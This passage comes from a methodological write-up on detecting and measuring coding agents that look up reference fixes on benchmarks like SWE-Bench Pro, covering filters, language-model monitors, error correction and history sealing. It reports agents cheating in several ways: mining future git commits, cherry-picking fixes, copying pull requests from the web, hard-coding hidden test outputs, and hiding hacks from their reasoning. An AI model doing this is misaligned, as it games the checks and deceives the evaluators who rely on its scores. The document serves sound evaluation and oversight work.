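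Recall is harder to measure, because the auditor has to find look-ups that the filter missed. The *FrogNano* judges reviewed only flagged runs, so their verdicts can't be used to estimate how many look-ups were in the other 1,953. The usual remedy is to read a random sample of unflagged runs, but the sample may need to be large. In the example, the broad rule leaves 700 runs unflagged, with 2 look-ups among them. An auditor who read 100 of these would have about a 73% chance of finding neither, and might wrongly conclude that the filter had missed nothing. With the narrow rule, which leaves 20 look-ups among 960 unflagged runs, the chance of finding none in a sample of 100 is only about 11%.

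### When the patch resembles the reference fix

Many auditors also compare the agent's final patch with the reference fix, which they can do without reading the transcript. A simple measure is

overlap = |A ∩ R| / |R|

where R is the set of changed lines in the reference fix and A is the set of changed lines in the agent's patch. If the fix changes ten lines and the agent's patch contains eight of them, the overlap is 0.8. Extra lines in the agent's patch do not affect the result.

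A high overlap between an agent's patch and the real change is a good reason to open the transcript. Superconductor, a company that compared coding agents on its own Ruby on Rails codebase, found a look-up this way. Its *Preventing agent cheating* reports that a patch from the model Composer 2.5 looked suspiciously close to the real change. The agent's work log showed that it had searched the project's pull requests, downloaded the current main branch, found the exact commit and applied it to its own copy with a single git command.

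Without the log, a close match to the reference fix has several innocent explanations. Some bugs have only one natural repair, such as adding a missing "not" to a condition. The task description may also supply the answer. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found several tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose issue text described the reference fix verbatim and listed the files to change. Similarly, the issue in the pytest task discussed earlier included the replacement line. In other cases, the agent and the developers adapted the same pattern from a neighbouring file.

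When an agent's patch matches the developers' fix, memory is the hardest explanation to rule out. An auditor might look for details that the bug doesn't determine, such as an odd variable name, the wording of a comment or an unrelated clean-up in the developers' fix. An agent is unlikely to arrive at these independently, but a model that saw the project's later code in training can reproduce them without opening a commit. Such details can therefore show that the patch is not independent work, but not whether the agent took it from the repository or from its training data. Only the trajectory can connect the patch to a source, and even that connection is uncertain because the agent may have opened a commit that it already partly remembered.

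Low overlap with the reference fix does not rule out copying either, because an agent can rename variables or rewrite what it copied. In *FrogNano*'s worked example, Django task 14122, the reference fix moves an existing loop inside a new condition and rewrites a comment. The agent's patch moves the same loop but keeps the old comment. Once the auditor drops the text that was already in the file, hardly anything is left to compare. The transcript, however, shows that at step 27 the agent downloaded the files of pull request 14122 from GitHub, and that the output included both the fix and its tests.

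At step 14 of the same run, the agent had searched the log for a commit that turned out to be an ordinary ancestor. The history-command rule would have flagged the run because of this harmless search, and an auditor who trusted the flag would have recorded a local history look-up even though the answer came from the web. The run passed, and the paper's appendix describes it as a confirmed case in which the behaviour could have changed the reward. This is hard to reconcile with the main text, which says that none of the model's hacking attempts succeeded.

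Similarity is more informative when the auditor can follow it through the run. After each edit, the AWS team computes one minus the patch's overlap with the nearest of several verified patches. The team built this measure to study how agents make progress, but an auditor could use it to check whether a patch suddenly matched the reference fix just after the agent opened a later commit. A sudden match is normal on SWE-bench Verified, where repairs are often a single small edit. A complete match in one step would be more suspicious on SWE-Bench Pro, because repairs there spread over more files and agents usually build them up one file at a time.

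### What fixed patterns miss

Every rule described so far recognises only the routes its author thought of. Many git commands can reveal old or new versions of a file, and other programs can read git's data because it is stored in ordinary files. An agent might also run a script whose contents can't be inferred from its name. Adding patterns after each discovery helps with known routes, but the filter's recall on other routes remains unknown. Zero flags therefore means only that the agent used none of the listed routes.

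One response is to list the allowed commands instead. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether memory systems help coding agents, permits only `git status` and two forms of `git diff` that show uncommitted work. A filter based on this list would flag any other git command, including ones its author didn't know about. But it would also flag every agent that reads permitted history, so it would measure look-ups even less precisely than the history-command rule. The filter is fairer when agents receive the list before they start, as they do in *MemDev-Bench*.

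Even this list covers only commands that run git openly, so the policy also forbids agents from reading git's data directly, reading copies of the project elsewhere on the machine, or reconstructing old content "by any indirect method". A filter can partly check the first two rules by looking for known file locations, but no fixed pattern matches every indirect method. To enforce the last rule, someone has to read the run and work out what the agent was doing.

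## Finding look-ups with a language model that reads the transcript

A *transcript monitor* is a language model instructed to read the record of a run and report whether the agent looked up the answer. It can take the agent's stated purpose into account, and it may recognise a look-up method that no filter lists. But its errors are harder to predict than those of a fixed rule, so auditors need to measure how often it is wrong before they trust its counts.

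### What a monitor reads and returns

Ludwig and colleagues at NVIDIA published the full prompt for their monitors, which they call judges. The prompt contains the project's name, the base commit's identifier and the whole run, including the agent's reasoning, commands and outputs. It states that later commits contain the reference fix and that the agent has to write its own solution. It then describes the four sources of answers, with examples, and instructs the judge to examine every turn and pay particular attention to the agent's thoughts. The judge explains its answer, then gives each source one of the three verdicts, from "not attempted" to "successful".

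The prompt doesn't list the base commit's ancestors, so when an agent opens a commit by its identifier, the judge has to infer from dates and messages whether the agent was allowed to read it. The NVIDIA team had removed all future commits from its containers, so agents were allowed to read any project commit that git could display without a download. The prompt leaves this out, and some of the local-git attempts that the judges recorded may have been ordinary reading. An auditor can avoid the problem by running the ancestor test first and adding its results to the transcript.

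*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* includes an example of a verdict that is useful because it cites specific messages, which a reviewer can check far faster than a whole transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working on a Django task from SWE-bench Verified, searched the history and found commit eed096574f. It noted that this fix was not yet in its copy of the code, then wrote the identical change, including the developers' comments. A monitor running on GPT-5.4 cited message 69, where the agent displayed the commit, and message 86, where it wrote the patch. The monitor gave the run a 3 on a scale from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (a clear violation that affects the result), and so did a human reviewer.

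Auditors also have to decide what to withhold from the model. Cursor's monitor, described by Jain, saw the problem statement and the full trajectory but not whether the run passed. This prevents it from treating a pass as grounds for suspicion, or a failure as proof that a look-up did not help the agent. By contrast, the Scale AI monitors in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) read only passing runs and also see the test output and the submitted patch. That suits a check on whether the agent earned the pass, but it leaves out every look-up in a failed run.

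### Choices that change the count

When Adams and colleagues described Poolside's monitors in May 2026, they were still deciding several parts of the design, including whether to judge a run with a single model call, an agent, or a larger program that coordinates the judging. A single call is cheap, but the whole run has to fit in the prompt and the model cannot run any checks. An agent can search a long record and test a suspicion, though its own run may then need auditing. Cursor used an agent, while the NVIDIA team put each run into one long prompt.

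Luo and colleagues first use a fixed scan to flag commands that touch git history, outside network hosts or files used in grading. For git commands, the scan also compares the output with the submitted patch. A language model acting as the main judge then reads every passing run, flagged or not, so a gap in the scan doesn't exclude a run from review. If the main judge labels the pass legitimate, a second judge checks for a violation without access to the first verdict. If the main judge labels it unearned, the second judge is given the main judge's reasons and tests whether the evidence supports them. Another model settles any disagreement. These disagreements changed 7.9% of cases.

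The Poolside team was also undecided about whether to flag all attempts or only successful ones. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on labelled coding runs and found that it became much more accurate when the labels marked every attempted shortcut, including those that failed. This is a practical reason to record both failed and successful attempts. Their detector reads the model's internal states, not its transcript, so the result may not apply to a monitor that follows a written prompt. Still, failed and successful searches start with the same commands, so a monitor that has to ignore the failures must learn a less natural distinction.

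Poolside's first monitors looked only for exploits the team already knew about, because the team wanted to calibrate the monitors before using them to discover new exploits. The team reported that the monitors worked very well on specific types of exploit, but it gave no error rates.

### Cursor's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Cursor's auditor examined 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. It found that in 57% of the runs, the agent had located the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web and copied the fix almost word for word. In another 9%, the agent had searched the local history for the future commit and extracted the patch. The auditor judged that the agent had retrieved the fix instead of deriving it in 63% of the successful runs.

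In one of the web look-ups, the agent queried GitHub for the list of files changed in the merged pull request, and the response also contained the changes themselves. In Jain's example of history mining, Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, displayed the fixing commit and then applied it with `git cherry-pick`, which copies a commit's changes into the current branch. Another agent found a web page that mirrored the benchmark and exposed its hidden tests and reference fixes. A third obtained the hidden tests and wrote the error message they expected directly into its code.

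These percentages have different denominators. The 57% and the 9% are shares of all 731 runs, or about 417 and 66 runs. The 63% is a share of the passes. Opus 4.8 Max scored 87.1% in the ordinary set-up, so if that score comes from the audited runs, about 637 passed and about 401 of those passes used a retrieved fix. If no run belonged to both the web group and the history group, about 483 runs would have retrieved the fix, and about 82 of them would be among the 94 failures. It seems unlikely that so many failed runs had retrieved the fix, so the two groups probably overlap, unless the auditor wrongly flagged many runs.

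The 63% therefore mostly reflects look-ups on the web. The figure for repository history is 9%, but agents could also go online, and it might have been higher if they could search only the history. Jain adds that attempts became more frequent when Cursor told Opus 4.8 to keep working without stopping, so both figures can change with the model's instructions.

Luo and colleagues found much more use of the history on the same benchmark. They compared models from the same company on tasks that all of them had passed, adjusting the set for the newest models. They confirmed violations on 36 of 49 tasks for Claude Fable 5 and 71 of 104 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on only 4 of 36 for Fable 5.1 and none of 96 for GPT-6 Astra. Git exploits account for most of the decline. They don't attribute the decline to better behaviour, because they did not equalise access to history and the network across the runs,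 and the newer models may have had less to find.

Jain reports no comparison between the auditor's verdicts and human ones. The score fell by 14.1 points after Cursor sealed the history and restricted the network. This drop supports the claim that look-ups affected the score, but it doesn't measure how many of the auditor's verdicts were right.

### The NVIDIA panel

Ludwig and colleagues compared their monitors with people. Their panel consists of three open-weight models: Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and GLM-5.3-Flash. Each model reads the run separately. Its four verdicts become one overall verdict, which is "successful" if the agent succeeded with any source and "attempted" if it tried at least one source but succeeded with none. The panel's verdict is the one that at least two models share, or "attempted" if all three differ. This is the middle verdict when the three are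 ordered from "not attempted" to "successful", so one extreme model can't decide the result alone. Fewer than 0.6% of outputs were unreadable, and the team counted these as "not attempted", which may have lowered the totals very slightly.

The table gives the percentage of runs on SWE-bench Multilingual, under the standard instructions, in which the panel found a successful look-up, split by source. A run can count under more than one source.

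| Agent | Network | Any source | Upstream | Local git | Memory | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | on | 43.8 | 28.4 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | off | 25.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.2 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | on | 71.2 | 60.4 | 0.0 | 13.1 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | off | 23.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.4 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | on | 79.2 | 63.7 | 0.0 | 20.7 | 0.1 |
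| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | off | 34.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 33.9 | 0.1 |

Most successes came from upstream with the network on, and nearly all came from memory with it off. None came from local git, because the team had purged the future commits. DeepSeek still tried local git in 33.8% of runs with the network on and 38.0% with it off, and GLM did in 18.2% and 31.3%. So the high success rates don't measure how often these agents would have copied from a history that still had those commits.

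The zeros are somewhat reassuring about the judges, because an unreliable panel could have reported successful history look-ups, or successful downloads even though there was no network.

The three judges are the same models as the three agents, so every run went to a panel that included the model that produced it. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) lists a preference for one's own output among the known biases of language-model judges. A model that routinely runs `git log --all` might also be more likely to consider it normal. Requiring at least two judges to agree limits this problem but can't correct a fault that all three share. The panel found attempts in most runs under the standard instructions, so it was hardly lenient overall. The human check can't show whether judges favored their own runs, because it covered only Qwen's runs and only the panel's joint verdict.

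For that check, two of the researchers labelled 400 runs, covering 100 tasks under each of four combinations of prompt and network access. In 87.8% of runs, they agreed with the panel about whether the agent had attempted a look-up, and in 82.3% they agreed about whether one had succeeded. The two researchers divided the tasks between them, so the study doesn't measure how often two people would have agreed with each other. The team also gave priority to tasks whose test results differed across the four combinations, so the sample was not purely random.

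### Why agreement is not accuracy

Percentage agreement depends heavily on how common look-ups are. If 95 of 100 runs contain one, a monitor that always answers "yes" will agree with a perfect human reader 95% of the time without detecting anything. We therefore need two numbers to evaluate a monitor. *Sensitivity*, which the previous section called recall, is the share of real look-ups it flags. *Specificity* is the share of honest runs it leaves unflagged.

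Both numbers follow from Ludwig and colleagues' published counts if we treat the human labels as correct. Each of the four settings covers 100 runs. The "ban" is an added instruction that forbids look-ups.

| Setting | Verdict | Agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, network on | attempt | 95% | 100% | 44% |
| | success | 93% | 98% | 58% |
| Standard prompt, network off | attempt | 87% | 98% | 39% |
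| | success | 70% | 50% | 76% |
| Ban, network on | attempt | 86% | 61% | 99% |
| | success | 77% | 30% | 100% |
| Ban, network off | attempt | 83% | 29% | 92% |
| | success | 89% | 27% | 97% |
| All 400 runs | attempt | 87.8% | 89% | 87% |
| | success | 82.3% | 71% | 89% |

With the ban and no network, the panel agreed with the humans about success in 89% of runs, and a monitor that always answered "no" would have done equally well. With the standard prompt and no network, the panel agreed in 70% of runs, and always answering "no" would have agreed in 76%.

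The totals for all 400 runs look good because the panel answered "yes" to nearly everything in settings where look-ups were common and "no" to nearly everything where they were rare. It was much worse at telling runs apart within a single setting. With the ban in place and the network on, it missed 13 of the 33 attempts that the humans found and 23 of the 33 successes, so its counts probably understate what the agents still did under the ban.

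These numbers may understate the panel's accuracy on history look-ups. Memory was almost the only source that could succeed without a network, and it is hard to tell whether an agent has recalled a function or worked it out. The judges also disagreed most in this situation, on up to a quarter of runs. A history look-up should be easier to spot because it leaves a command in the transcript. But the human check combined all four sources, so it doesn't establish the panel's accuracy on git alone.

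Human readers also have trouble agreeing. Two of the Scale AI researchers independently labelled 39 passing runs as legitimate or unearned and agreed on 34, or 87.2%. They also reported a *Cohen's kappa* of only 0.25. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was low because nearly all the labels were the same, so chance alone would have produced high agreement. When the researchers used three labels, they agreed on 31 runs, and their monitor matched them on all 31. This comparison leaves out the eight runs on which they disagreed, which were presumably the hardest. Even 31 correct verdicts in a row are compatible with an error rate of about 9%.

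Measured error rates vary widely between studies. In *Truthgate* (2026), which gave agents coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, a language-model judge caught all 55 cheats and flagged 4 or 5 of 202 honest runs. *Automated Transcript Analysis* tested how well monitors detected any unintended access to the answer on several benchmarks. The GPT-5.4 monitor had a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.84, and the Claude Sonnet 4.6 monitor had 0.42 and 0.95. Combining the two still meant trading sensitivity against specificity. Flagging a run when either monitor flagged it raised sensitivity to 0.75 but lowered specificity to 0.80, while a stricter rule that favoured agreement between them gave 0.39 and 0.96.

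Even these figures may somewhat overstate the monitors' performance, because the human reviewers in *Automated Transcript Analysis* could see the monitors' output while grading the test runs.

### Correcting the count for an imperfect monitor

An auditor who knows a monitor's sensitivity and specificity can estimate the true rate of look-ups from the rate of flags. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The flagged runs consist of the look-ups that the monitor caught and the honest runs that it flagged by mistake:

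flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a monitor flags 12% of runs, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate of look-ups is then (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85, or about 8.2%. In 1,000 runs, about 82 would contain a look-up, and the monitor would flag 74 of them. It would also flag 5% of the other 918, adding 46 false alarms for a total of 120, or 12%.

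The correction lowers the count when look-ups are rare, because false alarms then outnumber missed look-ups, and raises it when look-ups are common, because the reverse is true. For this monitor, the two errors cancel when the true rate is one in three. Nobody has measured the error rates of Cursor's auditor, but if they were the same as this monitor's, the correction would raise its 57% for web look-ups to about 61% and lower its 9% for history mining to about 4.7%. If the auditor's specificity were 0.91, the 9% could consist entirely of false alarms. That is unlikely, since the auditor could see the git commands, but a small percentage from an untested monitor needs more supporting evidence than a large one.

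Sensitivity and specificity are estimates, so their uncertainty carries over to the result. Suppose the auditor in the example flagged 12% of 1,000 runs and had measured the monitor on 100 known look-ups and 100 known honest runs. The method of Lee and colleagues then gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5% to 12.8%. Most of the interval's width comes from uncertainty in the specificity, so labelling more honest runs would narrow it more than finding more look-ups would.

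As with filters, an auditor who labels mainly flagged runs is likely to overlook misses and overestimate the monitor's sensitivity. The reviewers in *Automated Transcript Analysis* deliberately read a larger share of flagged runs than of unflagged ones. The GPT-5.4 monitor had caught 52 of the 62 violations they confirmed (84%), but the 10 it missed came from a large pool of unflagged runs, most of which they hadn't read. When they weighted the runs to correct for this, the estimated sensitivity fell to 70%.

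*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small, as it is for a weak monitor. The NVIDIA panel, for example, found successful look-ups in 34.0% of Qwen's runs under the standard prompt without a network. With the human check's sensitivity of 0.50 and specificity of 0.76, the corrected rate is about 39%. It would be 20% if the specificity were 0.70, and 50% if it were 0.82. All three specificities are plausible, since the estimate rests on only 76 runs.

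If the flagged rate is below 1 − specificity, the corrected rate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction in a study of peer review, sets such results to zero. This is sensible, but it doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about monitors with low sensitivity. A monitor that catches one look-up in five has about a 33% chance of flagging none in a batch that contains five.

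The error rates also have to come from runs like the ones under audit. Li tested three judges that decided whether patches from coding agents were correct, and the judges' error rates varied by agent. When Li corrected one version's score with error rates from the previous version, the error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Li's judges were not looking for copied answers, but the NVIDIA counts show a similar change within a single model. The panel's sensitivity to Qwen's attempts was 100% in one setting and 29% in another, so an auditor who used the first figure for the second setting would greatly overestimate the share of attempts the panel caught.

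### Hidden reasoning, long transcripts and unfamiliar exploits

A monitor that relies on an agent's stated purpose can miss cheating when the agent doesn't state that purpose. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes runs in which the submitted code contained a reward hack, but the agent left it out of its reasoning or presented it as legitimate. In *Truthgate*, the judge caught every cheat even when it read only the agent's final report. This suggests that those agents were open about what they had done, so the result may not hold for other models.

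Hidden reasoning is a smaller problem for detecting history look-ups than for detecting recall. If an agent runs a command that displays a later commit, the command stays in the transcript whatever the agent writes about it, and the monitor loses only the evidence of why the agent ran it. The NVIDIA judges rely on the agent's thoughts to detect answers from memory, so they could report almost no recall for a model whose reasoning is hidden, even if it remembered many answers.

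A transcript can also be too long for the model to read at once. The NVIDIA judges can read at most 393,216 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process). *Automated Transcript Analysis* notes that some evaluations use 100 million tokens or more on a single task, over 250 times as much. An auditor can split a long run into parts, but the agent may open a commit in one part and copy its code in another, and then neither part would show a successful look-up.

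A monitor also has to find the relevant steps in the full record of a run. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces HackBench, which tests this on runs of agents doing machine-learning research. Every command is numbered, and the monitor has to list the ones that belong to a reward hack. This is stricter than asking it to flag a whole run, because a monitor may reach the right verdict and still cite the wrong steps. Reviewers should therefore check the steps it cites. For repository history, a filter can help by marking every command that reached an outside commit, so that the monitor only has to decide what the agent did with that commit.

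A written rubric can also miss exploits that nobody anticipated when writing it. For this reason, the NVIDIA prompt includes an "other" category and states that its examples are not exhaustive. But giving the model more freedom can produce false alarms in unfamiliar settings. In *Automated Transcript Analysis*, the GPT-5.4 monitor mistook ordinary conversation between an agent and a simulated customer for leaked information. Both monitors flagged almost every run on a security benchmark whose tasks require the agent to look for things it isn't supposed to see.

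Adams and colleagues therefore combine their monitors with continuous review, in which people and language-model agents read samples of runs without a fixed list of exploits. The review agents found some of the exploits the team reported. The samples can be fairly small. *Automated Transcript Analysis* calculates that if people who catch 80% of violations read about 75 transcripts and find none, they can be reasonably confident that the true rate is below 5%. A monitor that catches half of violations would have to read about 120. Both figures assume that the reader would recognise the violation, which may not be true for a new kind of exploit.

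## Rescoring agents after the history is sealed

Evaluators have to remove the future history and run the agent again to find out whether it would have passed without seeing the fix. We call the removal *sealing* and the second run *rescoring*. The *score gap* is the score with the history open minus the score with it sealed, in percentage points.

Rescoring is a controlled experiment, so both rounds must use the same model, settings, tasks, prompt, agent software, time limit and tests, with the leak as the only difference. The result on a single task is still weak evidence, because an agent makes different choices each time it runs. For example, an agent might pass 420 of 731 tasks with the history open and 370 with it sealed, a gap of 6.8 points. It could have passed 80 tasks only in the first round and 30 only in the second. Some of the 80 would be tasks that it failed by chance in the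 second round, and nobody could tell which ones.

The limit on each run also affects the gap, because an agent can look up a fix quickly but may need hundreds of steps to work one out. The software in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, the AWS paper, stops an agent after 500 steps by default. *Claw-SWE-Bench* stops it after an hour. An agent that could have repaired the bug with a higher limit would fail in the sealed round, so the gap measures how much the leak helped within that limit.

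### Two ways to seal a repository

The simplest method is to delete the `.git` directory, which holds all of git's records, then create a new repository with the current files as its only commit. Cursor did this for the rerun that Jain describes, and *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* does it by default. In the earlier example with commits A to E, where B is the base commit and C is the fix, the agent would find one commit with the same files as B but a different identifier. A would be gone, along with C, D and E.

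The other method is *pruning*, which keeps the base commit and its ancestors and deletes everything else. It takes more steps:

```
git remote remove origin
git checkout --detach B
(delete every branch, and every tag that
 does not point to B or one of its ancestors)
git reflog expire --expire=now --all
git gc --prune=now
git cat-file -e C
```

The fifth command runs git's clean-up, which keeps any commit that a name or reflog entry still leads to, so the evaluators have to delete those names and entries first. The last command checks whether the fix still exists, and it should fail. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a study of training agents on long coding tasks, deletes the names with a low-level command because git may store them in two places. Rajendhran's *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* describes a similar clean-up for Superconductor's benchmark, which also deletes the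 temporary pointers git leaves behind.

It is easy to miss a step when sealing the history. The AWS team reports that it pruned future commits, but it lists only removing remotes and names and recreating one branch, with no mention of reflogs or a clean-up. If the old commits were still in the store, an agent could have recovered them with `git fsck`, and the sealed scores might still include a few answers looked up in the history.

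With the single-commit method, the agent can't read old commit messages, use `git blame` to see which commit last changed a line, or test earlier versions to find out when a bug appeared. The method can also break the project's tools, since some projects work out their version number from git tags. *One to More, More to One* (2026), another study of training coding agents, keeps the tags on ancestor commits for this reason. Cursor restored the original history before scoring, which protected the final tests but not the builds that the agent ran while it worked. The prompt in *Claw-SWE-Bench* would also stop making sense, because it tells the agent to compare its changes with the base commit, whose identifier would no longer exist.

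Pruning takes away much less. The agent loses older commits on parallel branches but keeps the history of its own branch.

However, pruning also leaves any answer that is already in the permitted past, as in the bluemonday repair. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes another case in SWE-smith, a collection of training tasks. The set-up applied each bug to the files without committing it, so the base commit still held the correct code. `git diff` showed the bug, and `git checkout` restored the original. Pruning would not have removed the correct code, but storing the broken files as the only commit would have.

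Pruning is the better method for rescoring because the experiment is supposed to change only the leak. The single-commit method is harder to get wrong, but it also removes the permitted history, so the resulting score gap includes the effect of losing both.

### Sealing only the history

The AWS experiment on SWE-Bench Pro comes closest to the ideal. The team ran thirteen models on all 731 tasks in the public containers, then again in containers with the same files but without the future history. The team disabled internet access on this benchmark, so agents could not have found the fix online in either round.

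After the history was sealed, Opus 4.6 fell 6.87 points, from 57.45% to 50.58%. Sonnet 4.6 fell 3.66 points, from 53.67% to 50.01%, and GPT-5.4 fell 3.32, from 59.90% to 56.58%. Among the other ten models, the largest fall was 1.12 points, for GPT-5.3 Codex, and two Gemini models scored slightly higher.

We need to know how much scores vary by chance to judge these gaps. The team ran each model five times with the history open, for 3,655 runs per model. It doesn't state how many sealed runs it made, but the sealed scores can't come from a single pass through the benchmark, since 50.58% of 731 tasks is 369.7, which isn't a whole number. For a second group of models, the paper gives sealed scores with margins of about 1.6 points, which is what 3,655 runs would produce. A single pass would give margins of about 3.6 points, so it is reasonable to assume five sealed runs per task.

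The standard error of a score *p* from *n* runs is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For Opus 4.6, this gives 0.82 points with the history open and 0.83 with it sealed. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 1.2 points. The Opus gap is nearly six times its standard error, and the gaps for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 are each about three times theirs. Chance is very unlikely to explain the Opus gap and unlikely to explain the other two. The other ten gaps are all smaller than one standard error.

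This estimate is too cautious because it treats every run as if its task were newly drawn. Both rounds used the same tasks, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out. The paper reports how often at least one of two attempts passes, which is 63.10% for Opus 4.6 with the history open. Subtracting the ordinary score leaves 5.65%, the chance that a first attempt fails and a second passes. That chance equals the average variance of a run on a fixed task, so we can replace *p*(1 − *p*) with 0.0565. The standard error of the gap is then about 0.6 points, if the sealed runs varied as much as the open ones.

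By this measure, all three large gaps are more than six standard errors wide. GPT-5.3 Codex's gap of 1.12 points is about 2.4 standard errors, so it may have benefited a little from the leak, though one such result among ten models could easily be luck. The smaller standard error applies only to these 731 tasks. The gap would vary more across different sets of tasks, because each set would leak in different places.

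The same paper reports more dramatic results for four Qwen models. The team also ran these models with the history open and an added instruction to inspect it. The table gives the models' scores in percent.

| Model | History open | History sealed | Gap | Open, told to inspect history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75 | 43.39 | 14.36 | 64.51 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 51.40 | 49.68 | 1.72 | 66.81 |
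| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 46.70 | 45.22 | 1.48 | 48.91 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 47.44 | 47.68 | −0.24 | 55.51 |

Qwen3-Coder Next lost 14.36 points, more than twice as much as Opus 4.6, although nobody had told it to look at the history. The paper's summary describes the models other than Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 as flat, which is true of thirteen of them but not of Qwen3-Coder Next. Its published score is 44.3%, close to its score here with the history sealed. This could be because its developers tested it without the future history, or with software that gave it less reason to look there.

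The added instruction required the model to read each file's history before editing it and to search for each symbol named in the task with `git log -S --all`. Because of `--all`, a model that followed the instruction would find later commits whether or not it was looking for a solution. In this condition, Qwen3.6 27B scored 17.13 points higher than it did with the history sealed, and Qwen3-Coder Next scored 21.12 points higher.

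These two figures compare runs that differ in both the prompt and the history, so they don't isolate the effect of the leak. The experiment lacks a fourth condition, in which the model receives the instruction and works in a sealed repository. Reading old commits might help a model understand the code, or it might waste steps. If the instruction alone raised Qwen3.6 27B's sealed score by two points, the leak would account for about 15 of the 17. Qwen3.6 27B's 15.41-point gain over its own open score doesn't isolate the effect of the leak either, because only the prompt changed and the future history was available both times. Still, the model hardly used the leak until it received the instruction, so a small gap under one prompt doesn't mean the gap will be small under another.

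*Claw-SWE-Bench* also changed only the history, on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual. It used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program, with web tools switched off. No model's score rose after the clean-up. Opus 4.7's score fell most, from 84.7% to 76.7%, followed by Kimi 2.6's, which fell 5.0 points. GPT-5.5's score changed by about a point or less.

The evidence for any single model is weaker than in the AWS experiment, because each configuration had only one run per task. The simple formula gives a standard error of about 3.2 points for the Opus 4.7 gap, so its fall of 8.0 points is about 2.5 standard errors, while Kimi's fall is little more than one standard error. The consistent direction of the changes is more persuasive than most of the individual gaps, because we would expect some scores to have risen if the clean-up had made no difference.

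An agent's score can change between runs even when the history stays sealed. Two versions of the same paper report sealed scores of 66.0% and 60.9% for OpenClaw with Qwen 3.6-flash on the full set of 350 tasks. That difference is slightly larger than the drop in Kimi's score. The average number of turns per task also differed, at 87.9 and 68.2, so something besides chance had probably changed.

### Closing the history and the web together

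Jain reports that Cursor's rerun replaced the history with a single commit and also blocked the network, except for a proxy through which agents could reach a fixed list of package registries, the public sites from which programmers download libraries. The resulting score gap therefore combines the effects of leaks from the history and from the network.

On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 Max fell 14.1 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell 20.7 points, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Jain doesn't give the number of runs, but even with one run per task in each condition, the standard errors would be only about 2.1 points for the Opus 4.8 gap and 2.5 for Composer's, so chance can't explain either gap.

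Cursor repeated the comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual at several *effort levels*, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. The table shows how many points each model lost. Empty cells are combinations that Jain doesn't report.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
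| Opus 4.6 | | | 0.9 | | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | | 1.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 | |
| GPT-5.4 | | | 3.5 | 3.8 | |

Every configuration scored lower in the restricted environment. Composer 2.5, which has no effort level in the results, lost 7.5 points. Among the Opus models, the newer ones lost more, and Jain concludes that this kind of reward hacking is far more common with newer and more sophisticated models. But GPT-5.5 lost slightly less than the older GPT-5.4 at both effort levels where Cursor tested them.

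The gap doesn't reliably grow with effort either. Opus 4.8 lost most at the two highest levels, but it lost more at low effort than at medium or high. With 300 tasks, each gap would have a standard error of around three points if Cursor ran each task once, so most differences between neighbouring cells could be noise. The large losses of Opus 4.8 at the top two levels are less likely to be noise.

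We can't divide Cursor's gaps between the history and the web, because the two effects don't simply add up. Suppose an agent can pass ten tasks only by looking up the fix, which is available in both places. It still passes all ten if we seal only the history or block only the web, because it can find the fix in the other place, but it fails all ten if we do both. Cursor's auditor had found far more look-ups on the web than in the history, which does suggest that the web accounts for most of the loss.

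Separating the two effects would take four sets of runs, covering every combination of open and closed history with open and closed web. The AWS experiment includes the two sets with the web closed. The gaps between them show how much the history helped an agent that could not go online, and they would probably be smaller if the agent could also look for answers on the web.

On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.6 lost 6.87 points when the AWS team removed the future history, but less than one point when Cursor removed the history and most of the network. This is hard to explain, because closing more leaks should lower a model's score by at least as much. If Cursor ran each task only once, chance could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. The two groups also used different agent software and prompts, and the Qwen results show how strongly instructions can affect a model's use of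 the history. Opus 4.6 may have looked at the history less often in Cursor's set-up. A model's drop in one set-up therefore can't be carried over to another.

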